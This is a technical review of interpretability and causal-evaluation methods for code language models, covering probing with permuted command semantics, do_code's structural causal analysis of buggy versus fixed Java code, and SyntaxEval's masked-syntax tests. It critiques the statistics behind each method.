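If acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), the gap can't be larger than the effect, so a positive gap guarantees a positive effect. A second condition, acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M), gives the same guarantee when M and M′ are swapped. Both probes have the same design, so this method also works with large probes that could learn a lot on their own.

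Jin and Rinard justify the conditions by symmetry. The model initially has no information about any command, so if all commands are equally common, training under M′ is like training under M with some command names exchanged. This makes acc(M, M′) and acc(M′, M) equal when two commands are swapped. But their main experiment used the three-way permutation from the table. For that permutation, symmetry implies only that acc(M′, M) equals the accuracy under the reverse permutation, which may be easier or harder. This probably doesn't matter much, because swapping just `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly the same results. Swapping left and right gave gaps that fluctuated around zero, as we'd expect from mirror images.

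The method also requires that the programs and prompts used for probing carry no trace of M, so Jin and Rinard used random programs instead of the model's own and repeated the starting grid in place of the final grid.

### New sequences of commands

The probing programs had 1 to 15 commands. Training had shown the model final grids after 6 to 10 commands, but never after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15. These are the approximate results for probes trained and tested on the same group of lengths, with the last column calculated from the other two:

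| Commands so far | Probe | Original meanings | Gap | Permuted meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 points | 36% |
| 6–10 | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points | 36% |
| 1–5 and 11–15 | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 points | 48% |
| 1–5 and 11–15 | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points | 51% |

Raw accuracy is higher on the new lengths, but the gap is much smaller. One likely reason is that a short program leaves the robot near its start, so its position is easy to guess whatever the commands mean. Anyone comparing only the raw scores would conclude that the model did better on lengths it had never seen.

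The gaps were also positive when Jin and Rinard trained the probes on one group of lengths and tested them on the other. This is better evidence of generalisation, since a probe trained only on programs of 6 to 10 commands cannot have been fitted to the other lengths.

But the short sequences are only partly new. There are only 5⁶ = 15,625 programs of six commands, so 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands should include nearly all of them. One of these is four `putMarker` commands followed by `turnRight` and `move`, which leaves the robot in the same place as `turnRight` and `move` alone. Programs of 11 to 15 commands are a stricter test, so separate results for them would help.

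The 2023 appendix looks for signs that the model merely recalls final states from training. The accuracy of the probe with two hidden layers on position fell from 93.3% after one command to 62.9% after eight, with no jump at six, where recall could start to help. The linear probe's accuracy on direction did jump at six, from 51.5% to 59.9%, so some recall is likely.

The positive gaps are good evidence that training on program text taught the model something about what the commands do, but weaker evidence that the model tracks the robot. Suppose the model has learned only that `turnRight` and `turnLeft` are opposites and that `move` is different from both, and its hidden states list the commands in those terms. The probe would then learn the original labels more easily than the permuted ones, even if it did all the tracking itself.

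### Swapping plus and minus

Relabelling is technically possible in a real language. A researcher could modify a Python interpreter so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds, rerun a set of programs and train a new probe on the resulting values. But some programs would crash or never finish, and the comparison probably wouldn't be fair. Addition is far more common than subtraction, so the two operators aren't interchangeable in the training data. A model may also associate a variable name like `total` with large numbers, which would raise a probe's accuracy under the original meanings and lower it under the new ones. The original probe could therefore be more accurate even if the model doesn't represent execution.

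Researchers usually can't control what a large model has seen, and real training data contains printed output, worked examples and error messages. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes models that train directly on execution traces, with a snapshot of the variables after each statement. Because those models see intermediate states in training, finding these states in their hidden states is weak evidence that a model can infer them from programs alone. Real programs also branch on values that can't be determined from the text, such as random numbers or replies from other systems. As *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes, a model can then at best keep a distribution over possible states, so a probe has no single correct label.

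The closest experiment on a realistic language changed the meanings of operators in the prompt. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language, then swapped the meanings of operators such as `+` and `-`. On human-written programs with random variable names, the swap lowered one DeepSeek model's accuracy in predicting final states from 95% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 97 to 98% right on these programs, but on much more complex machine-generated ones, the swap lowered its accuracy from 69% to between 26% and 39%, depending on how the prompt expressed the rules.

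These results are about answers rather than hidden states, but they suggest a way to tell whether the model or the probe computes the values. One could train a probe only on programs with ordinary rules, then apply it without retraining to prompts that swap the meanings of `+` and `-`. If the probe's output matched the values under the new rules, the model must have computed them, because the probe was never trained on those rules.

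### Execution state in larger code models

Evidence from larger models is mixed, and few studies have controls as good as the grid world's. The most negative result comes from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, which probed four code models for a variable's final value in real Python programs. For three of the four, the probe did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as guessing from all possible values. But the right value often appears in the prompt, and guessing among the visible values is right about 31% of the time. The probes scored 0.9 to 1.2 times that baseline, and none was clearly better than it.

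The same paper had more success with programs in which the model must follow a variable to a value that the prompt doesn't show. When any of six models gave a wrong answer, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing would. But the probe never did better than the model's own output scores, which often ranked the right value second.

*CodeRL+* (2025) uses probes to compare training methods. Each model writes programs, and a linear probe predicts the final values of the programs' numerical variables. The paper treats lower error as better alignment with execution. But it probes each model on its own programs, so one model may get lower error because its programs have more predictable values. The probe's training and test sets also contain different inputs to the same problems, so the probe can learn which values are typical for each problem.

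In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed two models as they edited code and ran tests to complete software tasks. The probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. Shuffling the labels as a control lowered the AUC to 0.50. This control shows that the hidden states contain a signal, but it doesn't identify the source. The probes may be detecting test results that are already in the agent's context, or task difficulty, since easy tasks are more likely to end in working code.

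They also report that probes can predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. However, the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, and each label applies until the next edit, so the code is often unchanged 10 steps later. The agent study needs a baseline that repeats the true current state. Jin and Rinard used one to check a similar claim about a robot's future states. One command ahead, the baseline scored 83.9% and their best probe 79.2%. Two commands ahead, the probe was slightly better, at 77.3% against 75.6%.

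When researchers can't reassign the commands, they can intervene on the hidden states instead. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) combines probes with activation patching for this reason. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on programs made up of assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, then asked it for the value of one variable. They replaced only the part of the hidden state that encodes the number with the same part from a program with a different number. The model's answer changed to the new number 92.17% of the time.

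The model appeared to track only the parts of the program state it needed to answer the question. A probe for the complete state would have made it look as if the model had learned very little. Patching also showed that the model still used a shortcut from early in training, which sends a number on line 1 straight to the answer, and followed the chain of assignments when the shortcut would fail.

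Using the model's own later layers to read a hidden state, as Chen and colleagues do, also avoids the problem of a probe that learns to execute code, because those layers are never trained on the researchers' labels. In a further test, they used a neutral prompt and let the model continue with any token. The model gave the right answer 3 to 18% of the time for states from before the first layer where both their probe and the model could read the answer, and 20 to 44% of the time for states from that layer, depending on the task.

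## Buggy and fixed code: adjusting for file length with a structural causal model

Probes and attention maps examine a model's internals, but many claims about what a model has learned rest only on its predictions. For example, a model that had learned what programs do might predict buggy code less accurately than the fixed version. Palacio and colleagues used do_code, their method for applying structural causal models to code models, to test whether bugs affect predictions. They found that prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, differed greatly between buggy and fixed code, but that the causal effect of bugs was almost zero. They attributed the difference to confounding, mainly by code length. The near-zero effect may well be right, but their figures give little support to this explanation.

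### The four steps of do_code

The researcher first draws a causal graph with a treatment T (here, buggy or fixed), an outcome Y (the loss) and covariates Z that are assumed to influence both. The researcher then checks whether the effect can be calculated from observed data if the graph is correct, usually by adjusting for Z. The last two steps are to estimate the effect and to test both the estimate and the graph. Palacio and colleagues do most of this with DoWhy, an open-source library for causal inference.

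The covariates describe the size and complexity of a method (Java's term for a function). Besides lines of code and the other counts already mentioned, they include the number of comparisons, error handlers and variables, the deepest level of nesting, and McCabe's complexity, which counts independent paths through the code. The paper justifies the arrow from these covariates to bugs by noting that more code tends to come with more bugs.

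For treatments with two values, do_code uses propensity-score matching. The propensity score of a method with covariates z is

e(z) = P(T = 1 | Z = z)

or, in this case, the probability that such a method belongs to the fixed group. The procedure matches methods from the two groups that have similar scores and averages the differences in their loss. For numerical treatments, such as the number of layers in a model, do_code fits a linear regression, and the coefficient of T is the estimated effect of one more unit.

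Palacio and colleagues then run four "refutation" tests:

1. Add a covariate made of random numbers. The estimate should stay the same.
2. Simulate a hidden common cause of T and Y. The estimate shouldn't change drastically.
3. Replace the treatment with a random placebo. The estimate should fall to about zero.
4. Remove a random part of the data. The estimate should stay the same.

### A large distance and a tiny effect

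The researchers trained their own models on Java methods from GitHub. Some were GPT-2-type transformers, and others were recurrent networks (a plain RNN and a variant called a GRU), which read one token at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The test set for bugs had 64,722 methods.

To measure association, they used the Jensen-Shannon distance between the losses on buggy code and the losses on fixed code. It compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

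distance = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

KL(P‖M) is the mean of log₂(P/M) over draws from P. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. (The paper defines the distance as the square of the expression under the root, but the values it reports for code length fit the square root.)

| | RNN | GRU | GPT-2, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between losses on buggy and fixed code | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
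| Correlation of loss with number of tokens | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| ATE after adjustment | −0.0003 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |

Palacio and colleagues write that finding null effects after high correlations "confirms the presence of confounding bias". They note in their guidelines that the ATE is in the same units as the loss, but the distance has no units or direction. If the losses had the same mean in both groups but a wider spread in one, the distance would be positive and the ATE zero without any confounder.

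The paper doesn't report the unadjusted difference in mean loss, which a fair comparison needs. Subtracting the ATE from that difference would show how much the adjustment removed.

### How much length could explain

Length can confound the comparison only if it's related to both loss and bugs. It correlates strongly with the loss for two of the three models. But the distance between the token counts of buggy and fixed methods is just 0.06, and the differences in the other covariates are similarly small.

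The distance between the length distributions of buggy and fixed methods limits how much length can explain. Suppose that bugs have no effect and length is the only confounder. Buggy and fixed methods of equal length then have the same distribution of losses, so any overall difference in losses must come from the difference in lengths. Under the data-processing inequality, passing two distributions through the same process can't move them farther apart. The distance between the loss distributions could therefore be at most 0.06, which is the distance between the length distributions, but for GPT-2 it was 0.67.

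All the covariates together could explain more than token counts alone. The squared distance for token counts is about 0.004. If the sixteen other listed covariates differed by as much, and all seventeen were independent within each group, the squared distances would add up to at most 0.068, which gives a distance of 0.26. The covariates are related to each other, so this isn't a strict limit, but it suggests that they can't easily account for 0.67 either.

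This argument assumes that the researchers calculated the distances for losses and token counts in the same way, which is doubtful.

### Individual losses or averages

One of the paper's figures, from a comparison of duplicated code, shows distributions of "bootstrapped" losses. Bootstrapping usually means drawing a random sample of methods with replacement, calculating its average loss, and repeating this many times. The distribution of these averages is much narrower than that of individual losses, and it narrows further as the dataset grows. The paper doesn't make clear whether the distances in its main results also come from bootstrapped averages.

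This makes an enormous difference. Suppose losses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the two means differ by 0.02. With n methods per group, the averages have a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 64,722 methods this is 0.0039, so the means are about five standard deviations apart. The table gives the distances for the sizes of three of the paper's datasets:

| Methods per group | Distance between individual losses | Distance between bootstrapped averages |
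|---|---|---|
| 666 | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| 6,664 | 0.008 | 0.60 |
| 64,722 | 0.008 | 0.99 |

The same negligible difference looks like a weak association in a small dataset and a near-perfect one in a large dataset.

If the 0.67 came from individual losses and the groups differed only in their means, the means would be about 1.9 standard deviations apart, which would be obvious in a scatter plot. But the paper's plot of loss against length shows the buggy and fixed methods thoroughly mixed, and Palacio and colleagues infer from it that bugs have a negligible impact. The figure for duplicated code also gives a distance of 1 for a 12-layer GPT-2, although the text says the division into two groups was arbitrary.

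Both results make more sense if the distances come from averages. A distance of 0.67 would then correspond to a difference in means of only about 0.0075 standard deviations. Either a tiny difference in length or a tiny effect of bugs could produce it, and there would no longer be a strong association for a confounder to explain. The code that calculated the distances should show whether they come from averages.

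### A loss that grows with length

Palacio and colleagues define the loss of a method as a sum over its tokens. If a model has an average loss of 2 per token, a method of 50 tokens has a total loss of 100 and a method of 100 tokens has a total loss of 200, though the model predicts both equally well. Summing therefore produces a correlation between length and loss that is not evidence that longer methods are harder for the model to predict.

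Averaging may not solve this. The researchers padded short inputs with filler tokens and cut long ones to make every input 300 tokens long. If the average covers all 300 positions and the model predicts the filler almost perfectly, the two methods get losses of 0.33 and 0.67, and the longer one still looks twice as hard.

However, some of the correlations are odd if the loss is a plain sum. The GRU's loss correlates at only 0.36 with the number of tokens in the same methods. GPT-2's loss correlates most strongly with the number of tokens and next most strongly with lines of code, but the second correlation is only 0.27, though longer methods normally have more lines. The researchers may have calculated the loss differently from its definition, or lines of code may be a poor measure of length in this dataset.

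The choice of measure can greatly affect how strongly results correlate with code length. *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced Galeras, a collection of Python methods for causal comparisons between prompts. The study asked ChatGPT to complete unfinished methods and compared its answers with the originals by Levenshtein distance, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. With a simple prompt, this distance had a correlation of 0.64 with lines of code and 0.67 with token count. For a similarity score based on the same kind of comparison, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.05. Changing the measure therefore removed most of the relationship with length, without a causal graph or any adjustment. For comparing buggy and fixed code, the obvious equivalent would be loss per token.

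### When the fix changes the length

Longer methods have more places for bugs to occur, so length plausibly confounds a comparison between buggy and bug-free methods drawn at random from a codebase. But Palacio and colleagues describe their test set as parallel collections of buggy code and the corresponding fixed code. If each method appears once in each group, the groups can't differ in the methods' original length, purpose or authors.

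Any remaining difference in length must then come from the fixes. Here is a typical one in Java:

```java
// buggy
return user.getName();

// fixed
if (user == null) return "";
return user.getName();
```

The fix adds several tokens, a line, a comparison, a return, a string and a new path through the code. Each of these is a listed covariate or directly affects one. In this dataset they are mediators, because the fix changes them and they change the loss.

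Suppose the fix lengthens a method from 60 to 70 tokens and the average loss stays at 2 per token, so the total loss rises from 120 to 140. If we adjust for length, we compare the fixed method with buggy methods that also have 70 tokens, and we find no difference. The increase of 20 is a real effect of the fix on total loss, and the adjustment removes it. But we can't tell from either result whether the model detected the bug. Without the adjustment, we would get the correct total effect of the fix on total loss, but few people care about that outcome.

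### Deleting comments

The second comparison is between 6,664 Java methods with comments and the same methods without them. Palacio and colleagues created the uncommented versions by deleting the comments. This was a real intervention, and nothing about a method influenced which version had comments. Length is again a mediator, since deleting comments makes a method shorter.

The estimated effects on total loss were 0.0023 for the RNN and 0.0026 for GPT-2, but fell to 0.0011 and 0.0015 when Palacio and colleagues added a random covariate. They rightly conclude that the estimates aren't robust, but suggest hidden confounders as the reason. A hidden confounder would have to influence whether a method has comments, and in this dataset the researchers alone decided that.

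Propensity-score matching itself is a more likely cause. If the covariates are almost the same in both groups, nearly every method has a score close to 0.5, and the procedure may match methods that have little in common. Adding a random covariate changes the scores slightly and produces different matches. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues had a similar problem. For one prompt, matching gave an effect of −314 on Levenshtein distance without a random covariate and −103 with one. Two other estimators gave −102 in both cases. Comparing each method with its own uncommented version would avoid the problem.

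The comment results also seem to contain a reporting error. For GPT-2's predictions of operators with and without comments, the revised paper's text gives a distance of 0.998, which means almost complete separation, but its table gives 0.002, which means almost none. All the token-level distances for bugs and comments in the revised table equal one minus the values that Palacio and colleagues gave in 2023, while the text still quotes the old values. The old values seem more plausible, because operators also have the largest estimated effect in the comment comparison. The distances for total loss, including the 0.67, are the same in both versions.

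### Edit distance between clones

Clones are nearly identical pieces of code. Type II clones may differ in names, literals, types, comments and layout, while Type III clones can also differ in some statements. The order of the clones in a pair is arbitrary, so there is no natural treated group, and Palacio and colleagues use the edit distance between the clones as the treatment and the difference in their losses as the outcome. They either adjust for differences in the covariates or use the number of tokens as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment.

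| | RNN | GRU | GPT-2, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type II, adjusted for covariates | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Type II, adjusted, with a simulated hidden cause | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Type II, token count as instrument | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |
| Type III, adjusted for covariates | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| Type III, token count as instrument | −0.18 | 0.72 | −0.25 |

The paper concludes that differences between Type II clones affect the loss and that differences between Type III clones have no consistent effect. This is its clearest positive finding about code, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The simulated hidden cause roughly halves the Type II estimates, although the paper calls them stable. The dataset was also too small for the placebo and subset tests.

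The choice of graph matters even more. For Type II clones, using the number of tokens as an instrument makes the estimates about 300 to 800 times smaller. The number of tokens probably isn't a valid instrument, since it affects a summed loss directly, but it may well be a confounder. Renaming a variable takes more edits in a long method than in a short one, and the summed losses of two long methods can differ by more. Adjusting for the difference in length doesn't remove this problem, because two long clones can be the same length.

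It is also unclear whether the outcome is the signed or the absolute difference in loss. Swapping the clones in a pair reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the edit distance the same. If the order is arbitrary, the signed difference and the edit distance should be uncorrelated on average, yet the correlations for Type II clones range from 0.45 to 0.60. Either the researchers used absolute differences, or the order in the dataset isn't arbitrary.

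### Layers chosen by the researchers

Palacio and colleagues also varied the size of the models. For GPT-2, the number of layers has a correlation of 0.725 with the probability the model gives the right token when that token is a bracket or semicolon, but the ATE is 0.018. They conclude that an ATE so close to zero demonstrates confounding, and suggest the size of the methods as a possible confounder.

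But the researchers chose the number of layers. If they tested every model on the same methods, method size can't have influenced how many layers a model had. Method size can make predictions better or worse, but it does so for all the models.

The two numbers are compatible without any confounding. In a simple regression, the slope β and the correlation r have the relationship

β = r × σ_Y / σ_T

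where σ_Y and σ_T are the standard deviations of the outcome and the treatment. The GPT-2 models had 6, 12 and 24 layers, so σ_T is about 7.5 if each contributed equally many predictions. With r = 0.725 and β = 0.018, σ_Y is about 0.19, which is an ordinary spread for a probability.

The paper doesn't state whether 0.018 is the effect of one layer, but it probably is, because the estimate comes from linear regression. Going from 6 to 24 layers would then raise the probability by 18 × 0.018 = 0.32, which is a large effect. If 0.018 were the effect of all 18 extra layers, it would be small, but this still wouldn't be evidence of confounding.

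The same issue affects the comparison of GRUs with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units per layer. The paper reports an effect of −0.000005 on the same kind of token and treats it as null. If this is the effect of adding one unit per layer, going from 512 to 2,048 units has an effect of about −0.008, which is small but over a thousand times larger than the reported number.

The interpretation of these numbers has also changed. In 2023, Palacio and colleagues wrote that the number of layers had an appreciable causal effect on the transformers' total loss, with an ATE of −0.0124. In the revised paper, they treat 0.018 as close enough to zero to indicate confounding.

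The small number of models is a real weakness of the layer comparison. A network's performance depends partly on its random starting weights, and with a single training run at each depth, the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of depth. Testing more methods doesn't help, and training more networks is expensive.

### What the refutation tests can't detect

The refutation tests mostly check whether an estimate is stable. Wrong estimates can be perfectly stable, including both of those in the invented example of type annotations, where length was first a confounder and then a mediator. With enough data, the tests would give roughly these results, in percentage points of accuracy:

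| | No adjustment for a confounder | Adjustment for a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0 | −18 |
| Estimate | +18 | 0 |
| With a random covariate | +18 | 0 |
| With a placebo treatment | 0 | 0 |
| With a random subset | +18 | 0 |

Both estimates are wrong by 18 points but pass all three tests. Random numbers are unrelated to the real confounder, so adding them can't remove its influence. A placebo treatment is unrelated to everything else, including the confounder, so its effect is zero even when the original estimate is badly biased.

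Simulating a hidden common cause is more informative because it shows how sensitive the estimate is to a confounder of a given strength. But the researcher has to choose a realistic strength, and the test can't show whether such a confounder exists or whether a variable the researcher has already adjusted for is actually a mediator.

An estimate near zero passes these tests especially easily, because there is little difference between staying the same and falling to zero. In the bug comparison, GPT-2's estimate was −0.0002 and its placebo result was 0.0001, half as large in magnitude. The GRU's estimate changed sign when the researchers simulated a hidden cause. Palacio and colleagues call these estimates robust, but all the values are so close to zero that they could hardly have failed the tests.

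They also write that the data can reject a graph during the identification step, and that all of their graphs were accepted. However, identification only determines whether the effect could be calculated if the graph were correct. A graph with arrows from Z to T, from Z to Y and from T to Y doesn't imply that any of the three are independent, so no observed data could contradict it. The paper's most useful check is a simpler comparison of covariates between buggy and fixed code. It found very little difference, which should have cast doubt on the arrow from length to bugs.

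### Prompt size in Galeras

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues faced a similar choice about controls when they compared prompts. In the basic prompt, they only asked ChatGPT to complete a method. In one alternative, they also told it to return only code. In the other, they used two messages to describe the function and ask ChatGPT to remove comments and optimise the code.

The average similarity to the original code was 0.40 for the basic prompt, 0.35 for the first alternative and 0.43 for the second. The alternatives therefore differed from the basic prompt by −5 and +3 percentage points. After adjustment, the most stable estimates of these differences were −5.1 and +3.3. The adjustment barely changed the results, as we'd expect if the researchers tried all three prompts on the same methods.

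The treatment affects prompt size, because adding a description makes the prompt longer. In a note to one of the tables, the researchers say they omitted prompt size for this reason, but in the text they list it among the confounders they controlled for. Controlling for it could introduce bias. If two prompts are the same length, the one with the description must contain shorter code, so the comparison would be between different kinds of methods. The researchers also describe another control as the number of tokens in the outcome, which the prompt can influence.

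The researchers conclude that the second alternative did better purely because of the information in the prompt. But it also had a different format and asked for optimised code. Their comparison is good evidence that these differences together improved similarity slightly, but it can't show which of them was responsible.

### Mediators in CodeSCM

*CodeSCM* (Gupta, Bhatt and Jana, 2025) divides a programming prompt into English instructions, code structure, names, and input-output examples. In its causal graph, these affect the model's answer through two unobserved mediators, the meaning of the code and the meaning of the English text. It counts any effect that bypasses both mediators as spurious.

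They measure the total effect of a part by removing it and recording how much accuracy falls. To measure its direct effect, they make a change that shouldn't alter the meaning, such as adding code that does nothing, adding a prefix to a function's name, or replacing "equals 5" in an example with "at least 5 and at most 5". These are the falls in accuracy for GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems of which it solved 81.71% with the full prompt:

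| Part of the prompt | Removed (total effect) | Changed without altering the meaning (direct effect) |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 42.08 points | 1.22 points |
| Names | 18.91 points | 1.83 points |
| Input-output examples | 5.49 points | 2.44 points |
| Code structure | 1.83 points | 1.22 points |

On another benchmark, removing the names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 42.86 points, while removing the instructions lowered it by only 19.05. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the problems. After they replaced the function names with a standard one, the model still used the original name in 11.5% of the HumanEval+ problems.

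The paper assumes there are no confounders and lists this as a limitation. The assumption is plausible, because the researchers edited every prompt themselves and nothing about a problem determined which version the model received. The assumption about mediators is much weaker. Adding useless code doesn't change what a program means, but it may cause the model to misread the program. The effect would then pass through the model's understanding of the code, and it would be wrong to call it spurious.

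Many of the direct effects are also very small. On HumanEval+, a 1.22-point effect amounts to two problems. On a set of 35 Python problems from a third benchmark, several of the effects are 2.86 points, or one problem. Gupta and colleagues averaged three runs, but the sample is still 35 problems.

### The case for drawing the graph

Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that do_code depends on its graph. They say that users must supply the treatments and confounders from their own knowledge, that evidence for one graph may not hold in another setting, and that the paper's covariates might be unsuitable for functional programming languages. The estimates also ignore hidden confounders and missing data. Palacio and colleagues would like future versions to find causes automatically.

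In *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-Based Code Generation*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) had a language model rephrase programming tasks, for instance to make them longer or more formal. They measured features of the prompts and the resulting code, then used an algorithm to infer the causal graph from these measurements. Using an algorithm makes it harder for researchers to choose arrows that suit their conclusion. But, as with file length and annotations, the measurements alone can't distinguish a confounder from a mediator. The researchers chose the rephrasing instruction themselves, so we know without an algorithm that the arrow runs from the instruction to the prompt.

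Ji and colleagues also give an example of how adjustment can fail. The difficulty of a task affects the quality of the prompt, and both affect the quality of the code. If difficulty almost completely determines prompt quality, a regression can predict code quality perfectly from difficulty alone, which wrongly suggests that the prompt has no effect. A researcher who adjusts for many closely related measures of code size runs a similar risk.

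Publishing a causal graph helps readers even if the graph is wrong. Palacio and colleagues drew an arrow from length to bugs and published the distances for their covariates, so readers can check that arrow and find it doubtful. If the paper had reported only the 0.67, readers might have believed that bugs make code much harder to predict. Joshi and colleagues warn about overstated causal claims, which are easier to notice when a diagram shows the assumptions.

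### Comparing each bug with its own fix

If the buggy and fixed methods are still in pairs, a researcher could use a much simpler analysis, subtracting the loss on each buggy method from the loss on its fix and averaging the differences. In a left-to-right model, tokens before the edit have the same loss in both versions because neither the tokens nor their context has changed. Their losses cancel out, so only the edit and the tokens after it can contribute to the difference.

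This would also make small effects easier to see, which matters because Palacio and colleagues present their near-zero result for bugs as a challenge to earlier findings. Suppose a bug adds 1 to the loss on each of 3 tokens in a method with a total loss of 120. The total rises by only 2.5%, which differences between unrelated methods could easily hide. The same effect might be obvious in a paired comparison of the tokens around the bug.

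A lower loss on the fixed version still wouldn't show that the model had recognised the bug, since the fix might just contain more common tokens. The researcher could therefore insert the same null check into methods where the value can never be null, and measure the loss only on the code after the check, which is the same with and without it. If real fixes lower this loss more than redundant checks do, the presence of a common check can't fully explain the drop. Methods where developers forget null checks may differ in other ways from methods where the check is redundant, so the two groups would have to be as similar as possible.

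## Masked syntax nodes and frequent tokens

Another way to test whether a model has learned syntax is to delete a construct from a program and see whether the model can restore it. Velasco, Palacio and colleagues (2024) did this with their SyntaxEval method in *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?* Two code models were worse at restoring constructs than at restoring randomly chosen tokens, and the researchers concluded, contrary to *AST-Probe* and similar studies, that there is no causal evidence that such models learn syntax. The differences may well be real, but they probably show only that a whole construct is harder to restore than scattered tokens.

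### How SyntaxEval works

SyntaxEval picks a type of syntax-tree node, such as a `for` statement, and masks the tokens that belong to it in a Python snippet. The model fills in the masks. SyntaxEval then parses the original and completed snippets and compares the lists of nodes in their trees. As a control, it masks the same number of tokens at random positions and averages the scores over 20 such maskings.

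The main score is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two collections share divided by the number in their union. Velasco and colleagues tested CodeBERTa-small (84 million parameters) and CodeBERT (125 million) on 8,000 snippets from recent GitHub commits. CodeBERTa's mean score was 0.88 with random masks and 0.78 with masked constructs, and CodeBERT's scores were 0.84 and 0.76.

They also estimated an effect for each of eleven node types, adjusting for seven covariates such as lines of code and the height of the tree. These are some of the effects on Jaccard similarity. (A comprehension is a one-line loop that builds a list, such as `[p for p in prices if p > 0]`.)

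| Masked construct | CodeBERTa | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| `for` statement | −0.269 | −0.101 |
| `for` clause in a comprehension | −0.059 | −0.053 |
| `if` statement | −0.163 | −0.118 |
| `if` clause in a comprehension | −0.070 | −0.040 |
| Comparison | −0.186 | −0.027 |
| String | −0.156 | −0.168 |
| Identifier | +0.016 | −0.075 |

Velasco and colleagues expected positive effects if the models had learned syntax, but only one of the 22 effects was positive. *SnipGen* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Velasco and Poshyvanyk, 2025) later says the analysis found no evidence that syntactic features influenced the models' accuracy. That is different from finding almost no positive effects, since an effect of −0.269 is a large negative influence.

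### A test that a perfect model would fail

A model that restored every token perfectly would score 1 with both kinds of mask. Its effect would therefore be zero, which by the researchers' criterion is no evidence that it had learned syntax. The effect is positive only if a construct is easier to restore than random tokens, and a model that had only memorised common tokens could achieve that on constructs made of common tokens.

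The main problem here is that the two masks differ in much more than whether they follow the syntax tree. Confounding is less of a concern because the comparison is a real experiment, in which the researchers decided which tokens to mask. The covariates describe the original snippet, so they are the same for both masks.

The researchers also note that scores varied more for masked constructs than for the control (for CodeBERTa, the standard deviations were 0.21 and 0.17), and infer that the models were less confident about the constructs. But each control score is an average over 20 masks, and averaging reduces the spread regardless of the model's confidence.

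### Ten masks in a row

Suppose SyntaxEval masks the `for` statement in this function:

```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

The function has 21 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation, and ten of them are in the loop. With the loop masked, the model's input is a function that sets `s` to 0, has a gap of ten tokens and returns `s`. The gap could hold a `while` loop, an `if` statement or several assignments. Someone who knew Python's grammar perfectly could fill it with valid code and still get a low score for not choosing a `for` loop.

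Ten random masks usually leave useful neighbouring tokens visible. If `in` is masked but `for p` and `prices:` are visible, there is hardly any doubt about the missing word. Studies of English have found the same effect. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) notes that random masks are easier to fill than masks over continuous spans when both hide the same share of the text. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) found that random masks let a model succeed by using shallow local signals.

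Long gaps are also difficult because, as Wettig and colleagues explain, masked language models predict each masked token independently of the others. If `()` and `[]` would fit a gap about equally well, a model that fills both positions at once may produce `(]`, which doesn't parse, even though the model gave high probability to both valid answers.

The results by node type also suggest that the size of the gap matters. A `for` statement and a `for` clause share their keywords and much of their word order, but the statement also includes the loop body. The statement's effect is about two to five times as large, depending on the model, and the effect of an `if` statement is two to three times that of an `if` clause. Velasco and colleagues suggest that models struggle with nodes that contain other nodes, and that pre-training on random masks may favour the control.

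### Wrong names and broken brackets

SyntaxEval's score compares two syntax trees rather than counting the tokens the model restored. Palacio and colleagues, who include a version of this experiment in their do_code study, say it compares the types of nodes in the trees. If the model replaces `prices` with `banana`, the program no longer works, but the score is perfect because the tree still has an identifier in the right place. If the model replaces one bracket with a name, much of the snippet may no longer parse.

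Identifiers may have had the only positive effect because almost any name keeps the code syntactically valid, while a random mask sometimes hides a bracket or keyword that the syntax tree depends on. Strings are harder when the mask covers the quotation marks as well as the text. The model then has to infer that a string was there, and the surrounding code would often accept a number or a variable instead.

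### High scores for long programs

The score also depends on how much of the program was never masked. Suppose a tree has N nodes, the model gets w of them wrong, and each wrong node replaces a correct one with a type that has no match in the original. Counting repeated node types separately, the trees share N − w nodes and their union has N + w, so

Jaccard = (N − w) / (N + w)

With five masked nodes, all restored wrongly, the scores are:

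| Nodes in the tree | Shared / union | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 / 25 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 45 / 55 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 195 / 205 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 995 / 1,005 | 0.99 |

A model that gets nothing right therefore scores 0.95 on a program with 200 nodes. Velasco and colleagues call scores above 0.5 acceptable accuracy, but this threshold means little without a baseline, such as the score from filling every mask with the same token.

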